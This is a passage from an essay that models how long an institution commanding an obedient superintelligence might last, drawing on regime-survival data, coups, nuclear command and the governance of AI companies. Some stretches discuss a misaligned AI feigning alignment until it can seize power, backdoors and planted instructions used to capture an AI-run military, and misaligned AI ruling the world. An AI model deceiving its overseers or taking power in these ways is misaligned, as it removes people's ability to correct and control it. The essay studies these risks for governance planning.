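Finnveden and colleagues distinguish two kinds of successful rebellion. In one, the army, the security forces or other essential supporters launch the revolt or allow it. In the other, the rebels win despite these supporters' opposition. Replacing soldiers, police and officials with loyal AI systems would prevent the first kind. A large enough power advantage over the rebels would prevent the second, and in the extreme case the institution could assign an AI to watch each person.

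By the paper's figures, renting enough computing power for one such AI cost about $10 an hour in 2022. Providing one for every person all year would cost $88,000 each, or about $700 trillion in total, several times the value of everything the world produces in a year. If the price fell a hundredfold, the total would be $7 trillion. A fall that large would take about 26 years at the slowest historical rate the paper cites, which is sixfold per decade.

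A dominant institution might need far less surveillance than this. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for space without permission. The main doubt raised in the paper is about cybersecurity, since a single hack might do more damage when power is so centralised.

Under this premise, loyal machines would do much to prevent mutinies and popular uprisings, which usually depend on whether armed people obey orders, but less to prevent a struggle among the few people who give the orders. The machines would not start such a struggle, but they would have to obey whoever the rules recognised as the winner.

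### Digital surveillance and the survival of autocracies

Existing autocracies offer a partial test, because many already use digital tools to prevent rebellion. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) notes that East Germany's secret police needed about one spy for every 66 citizens, whereas a modern government can buy software and train a small group to use it. The paper scores how much each autocracy censored, monitored or shut down the internet and social media, and compares those scores with which regimes collapsed between 2001 and 2017.

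About 3.7% of the regimes fell each year. A score one unit higher, slightly more than a standard deviation, went with a yearly risk of falling about 1.3 percentage points lower. Taken at face value, this would raise the mean lifespan from 27 years to 42, but the share of regimes lasting 200 years would still be below 1%. The result was not statistically significant under two other standard methods. When Frantz and colleagues looked at changes within each regime over time, the effect was close to zero.

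They did find that more digital repression reduced protest. In the typical year, 58% of the autocracies faced at least one protest, and a one-unit increase in digital repression lowered that share by 4 to 6 percentage points. This matters more now that protests have overtaken coups as a cause of collapse. The lack of a measured effect on survival may also partly reflect when governments buy the tools. An article on interest.co.nz reports that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import Chinese facial-recognition AI in years of unrest. If regimes adopt surveillance when they are already in danger, a simple comparison will understate how much it helps them survive.

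More recent research deals better with this problem but measures repression instead of survival. In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025), Carter and Carter examined 153 projects by the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 64 countries. They used countries without a project to estimate what would have happened in those that received one had they not. In autocracies, the projects increased surveillance, internet filtering and shutdowns, as well as arrests and other targeted repression over online posts. They had no such effects in democracies.

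Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that AI can ever make an autocracy secure, mainly because it would flag far more harmless citizens than real threats. If one citizen in 10,000 is a real threat, a system that is 99% accurate will correctly flag 99 people in a population of a million and wrongly flag about 10,000. Arresting everyone flagged creates new enemies, and ignoring the alerts makes the system useless. Citizens also learn to avoid detection, and local officials manipulate the data to please their superiors.

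Their strongest case is Iran. The government had installed AI-driven cameras to enforce its dress code for women, but these did not stop millions of people from joining the uprising of January 2026. The regime survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign militias. The death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

The number of false alarms depends on a system's error rate, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in concluding that better AI cannot remove the problem. A system that was wrong about one person in a million would flag about one innocent person for every 100 real threats. Their point about officials who distort the data is also weaker if loyal AI systems replace the officials. Iran arguably supports the case for lock-in, since a force willing to shoot saved the regime, and an obedient superintelligence could provide one that never refused.

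*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), also finds that AI brings autocracies problems as well as benefits. So far, there is good evidence that digital tools help autocracies repress people, but only weak evidence that they help autocracies last. People still run all of these systems and decide whether to act on their output, so this evidence is a poor guide to an institution that could automate both jobs.

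### How much longer an institution would last

Statisticians call the causes that could end an institution competing risks, because whichever occurs first ends it. If the causes are independent, their hazards add up, so removing one subtracts its hazard from the total.

Sandberg estimates that dictators rule for 12 years on average and would rule for 16 without ageing. On these figures, the total hazard is 1/12 a year and the hazard from everything except ageing is 1/16. Ageing accounts for the difference, 1/48, which is a quarter of the total, and removing it lengthens the average rule by a third.

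Removing most of the hazard has a much larger effect. Suppose an institution starts with the hazard of an average empire, 1 in 300 a year, and a superintelligence removes 80% of it. The hazard falls to 1 in 1,500 a year, so the mean life rises from 300 years to 1,500, and the share of such institutions that survive 1,000 years rises from 3.6% to 51%.

| Share of hazard removed | Mean life (years) | Last 200 years | Last 1,000 years |
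|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 51% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 600 | 72% | 19% |
| 80% | 1,500 | 88% | 51% |
| 95% | 6,000 | 97% | 85% |
| 99% | 30,000 | 99% | 97% |

The 80% is illustrative, and nobody has measured the true share. The earlier records give a rough idea of how much outside force contributed. Outside force closed 63% of the Benedictine abbeys that no longer exist. Of the states that Kemp counts as having disappeared since 1816, 70% ended violently, though foreigners were not always responsible. The outside share is much smaller for regimes, because insiders cause most breakdowns.

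The starting rate matters as much as the share removed. Regimes are the better guide to who holds command, and they break down at about 6% a year. If a superintelligence removed 80% of that risk, the rate would fall to 1.2% a year, and only 9% of regimes would last 200 years.

The causes may also depend on one another. In Caplan's account, foreign countries weakened communist rule by changing what its future leaders believed, so removing foreign influence would also have made each succession safer for the regime. In that case, removing it would reduce the total hazard by more than the share of regimes that foreigners overthrew directly.

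For an institution to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its risk of ending would have to be about 99.98% lower than the empire rate, or less than one in a million each year. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters alone threaten humanity with extinction or permanent collapse at about that rate. But they argue that AI systems with nuclear power or stored energy could survive years of darkness after an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption.

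They also point out that an institution need not be so stable at the start, because it could first make itself safe for a few decades and use that time to become safer still. If institutions had a 1 in 300 risk of ending each year in their first century, and that annual risk halved in every century after that, 51% of them would last indefinitely. This result requires the risk to keep halving, which none of the institutions in the earlier sections achieved for long.

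### A stable AI and a stable commander

*AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution that relies on AI systems pursuing fixed goals. In the plans considered here, people can still change the AI's orders, and the same remedies work much less well on those people than on the AI.

| Past source of instability | AI systems with fixed goals | People who command an obedient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Worldwide dominance removes it | Worldwide dominance removes it |
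| Ageing and death | AI systems do not age | Each death or retirement still requires a handover |
| New values | Resets, tests and votes limit drift | Commanders can still change their minds |
| Internal rebellion | Loyal AI replaces soldiers and officials | Insiders can still compete for command |

An AI whose goals never drifted could follow the order "obey the council" perfectly for a thousand years while the council's members, methods and aims changed completely. The founders could not apply the remedies for drift in an AI to the council, because they cannot reset its members to an earlier state or test copies of them in thousands of simulated crises.

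In the first section's illustration, an institution with a 1 in 300 yearly risk of destruction and a 1 in 100 yearly risk of capture from within had a 7% chance of avoiding both for 200 years. If a superintelligence removed all risk of destruction but left the risk of capture unchanged, that chance would rise only to 14%.

Founders could avoid this problem by giving the AI their own goals and letting nobody change them. It would then no longer matter who sat on the council, but the council would no longer be in command. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals they could not revise later. Founders may therefore be less likely to choose this design, even though it is more stable.

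Finnveden and colleagues think an intermediate design could be good, in which an institution resists every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. An AI could protect the voting procedure and leave the decisions to the voters. It would then have to disobey a commander who cancelled an election, even if it otherwise followed that commander's orders. Its designers would also have to define a valid vote precisely enough to settle cases like de Gaulle's return to power in 1958.

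## Causes of ending that would remain or be new

### Changes that an obedient AI would carry out

El Salvador's constitution barred presidents from serving two terms in a row. In May 2021 a legislature loyal to President Nayib Bukele dismissed the judges of the constitutional court. The judges ruled the same night that their dismissal was unconstitutional, but their replacements took over anyway and decided four months later that Bukele could run again. He won in February 2024. At that time an amendment needed the approval of two successively elected legislatures. Bukele's party used that procedure to abolish the requirement, and in July 2025 the legislature removed presidential term limits by 57 votes to 3.

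An AI that obeyed the president would have helped with all of this. One that obeyed the constitutional court would have had to choose between the old judges and the new ones in May 2021, and if it had chosen the new ones, it would have had little reason to object to anything afterwards.

Transformations guided by incumbents are the most common kind of regime breakdown since 1789, and an obedient AI could make them easier. Today they sometimes fail because subordinates do not carry out orders. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, he sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the members out and that he had not done so. An AI that simply obeyed the president would have cleared the chamber. Instead, 190 members met and voted unanimously to end martial law within three hours of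 the declaration.

Suppose that insiders try to capture an institution once every 50 years on average and that half of the attempts fail, roughly the share of coup attempts that have failed since 1950. The hazard of capture is then 1 in 100 a year, as in the first section's illustration, and 14% of institutions avoid capture for 200 years. If the superintelligence's obedience made every attempt succeed, only 2% would avoid it. Even if the superintelligence also removed all risk of destruction, an institution would then be less likely to last 200 years than one without any AI, which has a 7% chance of avoiding both capture and destruction.

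This is the worst case, because the AI would also stop plotters who held no office. If officeholders made half of the attempts and always succeeded, while everybody else always failed, the hazard would stay at 1 in 100. An obedient AI's effect on capture therefore depends on what share of the plotters it has to obey.

Sometimes two people claim the same office. In September 1993 President Boris Yeltsin dissolved Russia's parliament by decree, which the constitution did not allow. The Constitutional Court ruled against him, and parliament swore in Vice-President Alexander Rutskoi as acting president. For two weeks both men claimed to command Russia's armed forces. The army hesitated until 4 October, when its tanks shelled the parliament building in support of Yeltsin.

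A superintelligence would need a rule for those two weeks. If it followed the court, whoever appointed the judges would control the AI, as El Salvador shows. If it kept obeying the sitting president, nobody could remove a president who refused to leave office. It could also stop acting on new orders until the dispute was over, but then any faction with a plausible claim could paralyse the government. Provided that the AI kept essential services running, a pause would be least dangerous for a worldwide institution, since no foreign enemy could exploit it.

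A successor can also take office lawfully and want something different from their predecessor. Spain's dictator, Francisco Franco, named Prince Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969 and had him swear loyalty to the regime's principles. Franco died in November 1975. A year later his parliament voted 425 to 59 to replace itself with an elected one, and Spain held free elections in June 1977. An AI that obeyed Spain's head of state would have served Franco and then helped dismantle his regime. Most people would welcome that, but the same AI would also help an elected leader's successor dismantle a democracy.

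Over 200 years, a council whose majority changes every eight years has 25 majorities. If each has a 2% chance of abandoning the founders' purpose, 60% of such councils keep it throughout. If the chance is 5%, only 28% do.

### New causes of failure

The plans assume that the AI is obedient, but its engineers might be wrong about that. If there is a 10% chance that they are wrong, even an institution that never ended would have at most a 90% chance of keeping command. The loss could also leave AI systems in power instead of another human government. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that if people deploy advanced AI widely without solving the alignment problem, misaligned AI systems will likely rule the world.

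Years of good behaviour might be only weak evidence that an AI is obedient. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that a misaligned AI could pretend to be aligned, during training and afterwards, until it was able to take power. Suppose the founders think there is a 10% chance that their AI is disobedient, and that a disobedient AI would have a 2% chance each year of revealing itself. After 50 years without an incident, the chance that it is disobedient falls to about 4%. But if a disobedient AI would wait longer than 50 years before acting, the chance is still 10%.

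A second new cause is a fault that every copy shares. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Keeping many copies of an AI protects it against accidents that strike one copy at a time. If five copies each had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, all five would fail in the same year about once in ten billion years. But if one failure in a hundred had a cause that affects all five, they would all fail about once in 10,000 years.

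*AGI and Lock-in* raises a related problem with having one central system interpret the institution's goals, since a mistake there would spread to every AI that relied on it. The paper suggests using several interpreters that settle their disagreements before anyone acts. Like a majority vote, this helps less if the interpreters are copies of one model. Using different designs would make a shared fault less likely, but engineers would have to make each one obedient. Individual human officials are much less reliable than such systems might be, but they differ enough that they seldom all make the same mistake at once.

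Command of a superintelligence would also be worth more than any throne, so rivals would put more effort into seizing it. In Gordon Tullock's standard model of contests, each rival's chance of winning equals his share of the total effort. Two equal rivals each put in effort worth a quarter of the prize, so a prize ten times as valuable attracts ten times the effort. A usurper would also be safer after winning, because an obedient superintelligence could protect him from his first day. By comparison, about one Roman emperor in six died violently within a year of taking power.

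MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways to seize an AI-controlled military, including hacking, hidden backdoors and instructions that insiders plant. They expect the danger to come from foreign enemies, the companies that build the systems and leaders already in office. The incumbents would also put more effort into defence, and the AI could watch almost everybody with access to it, though this monitoring would be least effective against the few people who could order the AI to stop watching them.

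Worldwide dominance would remove the threat of conquest, but conquest has also ended some very bad regimes. In January 1979 Vietnamese troops drove the Khmer Rouge from power after at least 1.5 million Cambodians had died under its rule, and three months later Tanzania's army overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda. Other people escaped by leaving, including about three million East Germans who had moved west by the time their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. The subjects of a worldwide institution would have no foreign army to free them or foreign country to flee to. If the superintelligence removed a cause of ending, it would prolong a tyrannical council's rule as much as a good one's.

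### Calendar years or events

So far, every hazard has been a risk per calendar year. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They illustrate this pace by imagining the history of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The Second World War would last about seven months, and 30 newly independent states would write constitutions within a year.

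If the causes that end institutions sped up tenfold, a mean lifespan of 300 years would become 30. Only 3.6% of institutions would last a century, the same share that would otherwise last a thousand years. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a reason to expect some acceleration. Wars and major shifts of power come largely from social processes and technological progress, and faster thinking would speed up both.

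The case for measuring risk in calendar years is that people would not speed up. Officials would still serve fixed terms, children would take as long to grow up, and a conspirator would still need time to win colleagues' trust. The historical record also counts against a simple link between technical change and the disappearance of states. The world economy grew more than ten times as fast between 1950 and 2000 as between 1500 and 1800, yet states disappeared less often. Constitutions fit a link with technical change a little better, since their average lifespan fell from 21 years before the First World War to 12 afterwards.

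But human slowness could itself be dangerous in a world that changes much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to a century of normal technological change in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

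The answer probably lies between the two clocks. The table takes an institution with a mean life of 300 years and multiplies different parts of its hazard by ten.

| Part of the hazard that speeds up | Mean life (years) | Last 100 years | Last 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 72% | 51% |
| A tenth | 158 | 53% | 28% |
| Half | 55 | 16% | 3% |
| All | 30 | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| All, but only for the first ten years | 223 | 53% | 38% |

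Speeding up even a tenth of the hazard nearly halves the mean life. The last row is the most plausible for an institution that quickly becomes dominant, because it could then slow technical change, as Goertzel's AI Nanny was meant to do. Such an institution's first decade would be as dangerous as an ordinary century. An institution that still had rivals could not safely slow technical change, so one of the middle rows might describe it better.

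### Command of nuclear weapons

Command of nuclear weapons is the nearest precedent for a command that very few people hold and that others badly want to keep out of the wrong hands. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and by 2026 they had possessed them for a combined total of about 500 years. This total counts Russia as a continuation of the Soviet Union and dates Israel's weapons from about 1967 and India's and Pakistan's from their 1998 tests.

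On a rough count, four regimes have ended in that time while they had nuclear weapons. The Soviet regime fell in 1991, and Yeltsin overturned Russia's constitutional order in 1993. Pakistan's army overthrew an elected government in 1999, and the regime that followed gave way to elected rule in 2008. Four endings in 500 years is a rate of 0.8% a year, much lower than the 6% for regimes in general. At that rate, about 20% of regimes would last 200 years. But with so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.2% to 2%, so the share lasting 200 years could be anywhere from 67% to 2%.

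Nuclear weapons may not have caused the low rate, since most of the states that built them were already stable or powerful, and all of the years fall in the safer period since 1945. The causes of the four endings are more informative, because all of them came from inside. The weapons probably discouraged invasion, but they gave these regimes little protection against their own officials.

The Soviet case ended well but came close to disaster first. On 18 August 1991, plotters detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his villa in Crimea and cut his communications, including the link to the briefcase he needed to authorise a nuclear launch. One of the plotters was the defence minister, who had his own briefcase. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

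When Gorbachev resigned on 25 December 1991, his nuclear briefcase went to Yeltsin the same evening. Command of the Soviet weapons barely lapsed when the state broke up, because the same officers in Moscow continued to run the system. Moving the weapons into one country took longer. Ukraine alone had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory, though Moscow kept the means to launch them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the last of their warheads to Russia by the end of 1996, after years of American pressure and funding. If a worldwide institution broke up, there would be no outside power to provide such pressure or funding.

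South Africa's government destroyed its nuclear weapons before it gave up power. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon ordered the dismantling of the country's six finished bombs. Workers finished the job by mid-1991, and he told the public about it in March 1993, a year before the election that ended white rule. De Klerk said the bombs had lost their purpose with the end of the Cold War. Some observers suspect that he also did not want a black majority government to inherit them. A commander who distrusted his likely successors could order a superintelligence to shut down for good, or to obey nobody after him.

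The nuclear record is probably too favourable a guide to command of a superintelligence. A faction gains little at home by seizing a bomb, but it could use a superintelligence to arrest rivals, run ministries and control crowds. Nuclear orders also pass through people who may hesitate, whereas an AI that obeyed the president would have no reason to check an order with anyone else. In the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency in 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military commanders to check any unusual order from the White House with him or the secretary of state.

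### The governing bodies of AI companies

The first institution to command a superintelligence might be the company that built it, and the leading AI companies have often changed how they are governed. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a company, controlled by the non-profit's board, that could pay investors limited returns.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him had lost their seats. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without its staff. If an obedient superintelligence could have done the staff's work, the board might not have had to take him back.

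In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after objections from former employees and others. The restructuring of October 2025 turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose against profit. The non-profit received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint the board. OpenAI has had two new legal structures and one forced change of board in ten years, or about 0.3 changes a year, which is six times the rate at which French regimes have broken down since 1789.

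The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from Anthropic, has had the right to elect four of the company's seven directors since February 2026, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). It began as a committee in the company's 2021 investment documents and became a trust of five people in 2023, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees themselves.

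The trust's power has no end date, but its members have changed quickly. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as of October 2026. Four of the original five were gone after about three years, leaving only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, and one seat was empty. A body can survive such turnover, as the Venetian republic did.

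The trust's powers can change too. Under the design Anthropic described in 2023, the trustees can agree on amendments with the board or with the other shareholders, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, complained in October 2026 that the trust agreement was still secret, so outsiders could not check how such a change would work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's filing later that month that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

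Anthropic's leaders have already changed the balance of power once by lawful means. In September 2026, the company asked its shareholders to give its seven founders voting control over most corporate matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. When the company went public in November, the founders jointly received one share with 50.1% of the general vote. That vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose, and the trust kept its majority on the board.

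The new rules address some of the problems above. If the founders cannot agree on how to use their share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders, as Lichtenberg explains. The share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would make a sudden takeover harder. But these rules are for shareholders and directors, and do not settle whose orders an AI should follow during a dispute.

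Few companies have given the guardians of a mission power to override investors. A paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, described in Fortune (2026), counts only three, of which one failed, one has broken down once and the third is Anthropic. Young companies often change their structure as they raise money, so these arrangements may become more stable with age. But a company that built a superintelligence within the next few years would take command under rules tested for less than a decade.

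## Testing a plan for centuries of command

A plan for centuries of command should state how long the commanding institution must last and how sure its founders want to be that it will. Together, these fix the mean lifespan the institution needs. If its yearly risk of ending is constant, a chance s of lasting t years requires a mean life of

t / ln(1/s).

If the risk of ending is the same every year, a 90% chance of lasting 500 years requires a mean lifetime of about 4,750 years, 16 times the 300-year mean for empires. A 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years requires a mean of about 99,500 years, roughly 20 times as long as states have existed.

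| Requirement | Mean life needed (years) | Cut needed in the empire rate (1 in 300 a year) | Cut needed in the regime rate (6% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of 200 years | 1,900 | 84% | 99.1% |
| 90% chance of 500 years | 4,750 | 94% | 99.6% |
| 99% chance of 1,000 years | 99,500 | 99.7% | 99.98% |

The lowest rates in the larger samples, for states since 1945 and for internal failure in Benedictine abbeys, are both about 0.06% a year. That implies a mean lifespan of about 1,700 years, which is too short for even the easiest requirement in the table.

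The risk can vary from year to year, as long as the yearly risks add up to no more than ln(1/s). For a 90% chance of survival, this limit is about 0.105. If the risk were 1% a year in the founding decade, that decade would add 0.1 to the total, and the risk in the other 490 years would have to average about 1 in 91,000 a year. At the rate for regimes, the total would pass the limit in less than two years. A planner should therefore look hardest at the first decades, when the rules are untested.

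### Weighing history against permanence

A planner may be unsure whether history is a good guide or whether advanced AI would make institutions almost permanent. The way to combine the two views is to work out the chance of survival under each and average the results, weighted by how likely each view is to be right. Suppose a planner gives 70% credence to a 300-year mean and 30% to near-permanence. The chance of survival is then

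0.7 × exp(−t/300) + 0.3,

or 43% at 500 years and 32% at 1,000.

More than nine-tenths of the chance of lasting 1,000 years comes from the possibility of near-permanence, so the planner's credence in it matters far more than the historical mean. Replacing the 300-year mean with 155 years, the lowest average for states and empires, gives a 30% chance of lasting 1,000 years, and using the highest average, 326 years, gives 33%. With the mean kept at 300 years, raising the credence in near-permanence from 10% to 50% raises the chance from 13% to 52%. To reach a 90% chance of lasting 500 years, the planner would need to be 88% sure of near-permanence.

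Averaging the hazards instead would give only a 10% chance of surviving 1,000 years, which is too low, as in the earlier example of state death before and after 1945. Ord notes that the economist Martin Weitzman found the same effect in discount rates, the yearly rates at which economists mark down future benefits. Survival is also evidence for near-permanence, but it builds up slowly. A century without an ending would raise the planner's credence only from 30% to 37%.

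The case for a high credence is that the causes of past upheavals may be ending. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. The essay uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the process described earlier, in which an institution uses each secure period to obtain a longer one. Suppose the first period lasts 10 years and each later one is twice as long as the one before. With a 5% chance of failure in each period, 70% of institutions would survive seven periods, or 1,270 years, and 42% would last more than a million years. With a 20% chance, only 21% would survive seven periods.

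However, Forethought considers the persistence of values much more important than the survival of any particular regime. For example, it suggests that the American founders' liberal values might shape a world order after advanced AI arrives. That could happen even if the US government had lost command long before.

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. Little follows from this about which institution will then be in command. If an institution has a 1 in 300 chance each year of ending and the same chance of becoming permanent, it has only an even chance of becoming permanent before it ends.

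The relevant credence is therefore that one particular institution will be permanent, which requires several things to go right. For illustration, suppose there is an 80% chance that the AI stays obedient, a 60% chance that the institution then achieves worldwide dominance, and a 40% chance that it also prevents capture by insiders. The credence in permanence is then 19%, and the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 22%. The 40% is the hardest to defend, because insiders have caused most regime breakdowns and an obedient AI might help them.

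A planner can also consider cases other than near-permanence and the historical average. For example, the planner might give 40% to a mean duration of 300 years, 20% to a mean of 1,500 years because AI removes most of what ends institutions, 20% to near-permanence, and 20% to a mean of 55 years because events speed up. The chance of lasting 1,000 years is again 32%, but about a third of it now comes from the 1,500-year case.

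### One institution, a succession, or several that must agree

The simplest plan gives command to one permanent institution. Another plan accepts that institutions end and tries to make sure that each one passes command to a good successor. Suppose handovers happen at a yearly rate h, and each is good with chance p, meaning that the successor keeps to the founders' purpose and accepts the limits on its power. Bad handovers then happen at a rate of h(1 − p), and the chance of having none by time t is

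exp(−ht(1 − p)).

If h is 1 in 300 and p is 0.8, the chance is 72% over 500 years and 51% over 1,000. For a 90% chance over 500 years, p would have to be 0.94.

A p of 80% is probably optimistic for unplanned endings. Only 101 of the 218 international organisations that ended (46%) had a successor or merged with another body, and some successors took over only part of the work. If p is 46%, the chance of no bad handover in 1,000 years falls to 17%.

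Planned handovers could go better than unplanned ones, but shorter terms mean more of them. With 50-year terms, there are 19 handovers in 1,000 years. Even if nothing else could end the institution, the chance that all 19 go well is 68% if each has a 98% chance of going well, and about 1% if each has an 80% chance.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues for an interim arrangement of this kind in case the first project to build AGI becomes a world government. It argues that people will design a better government once they have had more time to think and AI to help them. Its model is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that started under an interim agreement in 1964 and replaced it with a permanent one in 1973. That planned handover worked, but the permanent arrangement lasted only until 2001, when Intelsat became a private company.

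A commander's deadline may be harder to enforce than to write. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses the Roman dictators, whom the republic appointed in emergencies for at most six months. Cincinnatus resigned after 16 days in 458 BC. Rost attributes the system's success to social expectations and to the consequences a dictator would face for staying on. These restraints failed once commanders had armies loyal to them, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. A superintelligence could enforce a deadline by refusing orders from a commander whose term had ended, but only if no commander could order it to drop the rule.

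A third approach is to require several institutions to agree. Suppose three institutions must all approve any important order, each has a 1 in 300 chance a year of falling into the wrong hands, and restoring one takes ten years on average. The plan fails only if all three are in the wrong hands at once. If they fall independently, the plan lasts about 101,000 years on average, which meets even the strictest requirement in the first table.

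That result depends heavily on the parts failing independently. Engineers call failures that share a cause common-cause failures, and Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that they can undo the benefit of redundancy. A standard way to model them is to assume that a fixed share of each part's failures affect every part at once.

| Plan, with a rate of 1 in 300 a year | No failure in 500 years | No failure in 1,000 years |
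|---|---|---|
| One permanent institution | 19% | 3.6% |
| A succession, with 80% of handovers good | 72% | 51% |
| Three that must agree, independent | 99.5% | 99% |
| Three that must agree, one fall in ten shared | 84% | 71% |
| Three that must agree, half of falls shared | 43% | 19% |
| Three that must agree, independent, never put right | 47% | 10% |

Adding a fourth or fifth institution hardly helps once most of the risk of failure comes from causes the institutions share. History suggests that this shared risk could be large. About seven in ten of the Benedictine abbeys open at the time closed in 1802 and 1803, and about a fifth of the world's regimes broke down in 1848.

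A superintelligence could add another shared cause of failure. Rost points out that a secretive central bank may still answer to a legislature that can replace its leaders, so one check can make up for the weakness of another. Rost argues that these checks would fail together if the overseers were too far behind an AI to judge its work. Rost is writing about an AI that holds some authority of its own, but the same problem could affect three councils that command an obedient AI. If all three rely on the same system to explain what an order would do, one misleading explanation could lead them all to approve it.

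The benefit also depends on members falling rarely and being restored quickly. If three independent institutions each fell at the regime rate of 6% a year and took only ten years to restore, all three would be in the wrong hands at the same time after about 80 years on average.

Requiring unanimity also means that any one of the three could block urgent orders if it were in the wrong hands. At the empire rate, at least one would be in the wrong hands about 9% of the time. Letting any two decide would reduce this problem, but two would be in the wrong hands at once after an average of only about 1,750 years.

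Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a compromise among nine founding countries. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as which goals to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. No decision could reach two-thirds of the votes without the United States, so a captured American government could block any major decision, though it would need the agreement of at least five other founders to make one.

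The proposal backs these voting rules with physical controls. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to decrypt it. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches in the data centres, in case the United States tried to seize the centres. If any one country could use the switches alone, and each had a 1 in 300 chance a year of misusing them, a wrongful shutdown would happen every 33 years on average.

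The proposal also includes a planned handover. The founders would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This combination looks more promising than a single permanent institution, though the founders are close allies and might be vulnerable to the same political movements. Forethought also acknowledges that a joint project could be slow and bureaucratic and fall behind its competitors.

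### Whether an ending would be a loss

These calculations count survival as success, but a long-lasting command is dangerous if the commander is bad. Forethought argues that people who seek and win absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a world dictator would never have to listen to an opposing argument.

Endings can also be useful under ordinary leaders. IEET's *Institutional Longevity* argues that democracies are tolerable because the people in power eventually retire and others replace them. According to 250bpm's *Institutional Senescence*, institutions gradually accumulate bad arrangements until they barely work. For example, a rule that makes a medical treatment unavailable may lead patients to bribe doctors, which adds corruption to the original problem. The traditional remedy is a war or revolution that destroys the institution, which is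 a terrible way to reform it but removes some of the faults.

Permanent command might be objectionable even if the commander is good. In the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, which Rost applies to AI, people are dominated if somebody has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, whether or not he uses it. On this view, people under a kind council that nobody could challenge would still be unfree.

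The opposing argument is that some protections, such as a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation, are useless if they lapse even once. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from ever becoming permanent, and that people might want to protect basic rights in the same way. Waiting can also close off good options. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares some agreements about the future to insurance, which nobody can buy after lightning has struck the house. Rival countries might agree to share power while each still fears losing, but their agreement would do little without something lasting to enforce it.

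The chance of having a good commander centuries from now depends on whether bad commanders leave office. Suppose the first commander is good, each new one has an 80% chance of being good, and good commanders stay in office for 300 years on average. If bad commanders leave as often as good ones, there is an 81% chance that a good one is in office after 1,000 years. If bad commanders never leave, the chance is 51% after 1,000 years and less than 4% after 5,000.

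If the first commander also has only an 80% chance of being good, making it permanent and continuing turnover both give an 80% chance of a good commander at any later date. But making it permanent carries a 20% chance of a thousand bad years in a row, compared with 1.4% under turnover. Under turnover, though, most people's descendants would live under a bad commander at some point.

Turnover therefore looks better if people can survive and recover from a bad commander, or will later know more about how to choose a good one. Permanence looks better if a single bad commander could do irreversible harm and the founders have good reason to trust the first commander more than its successors. But most founders think they have such a reason. The intermediate design in *AGI and Lock-in*, with a few permanent protections and replaceable commanders, could partly avoid this dilemma.

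### Two objections

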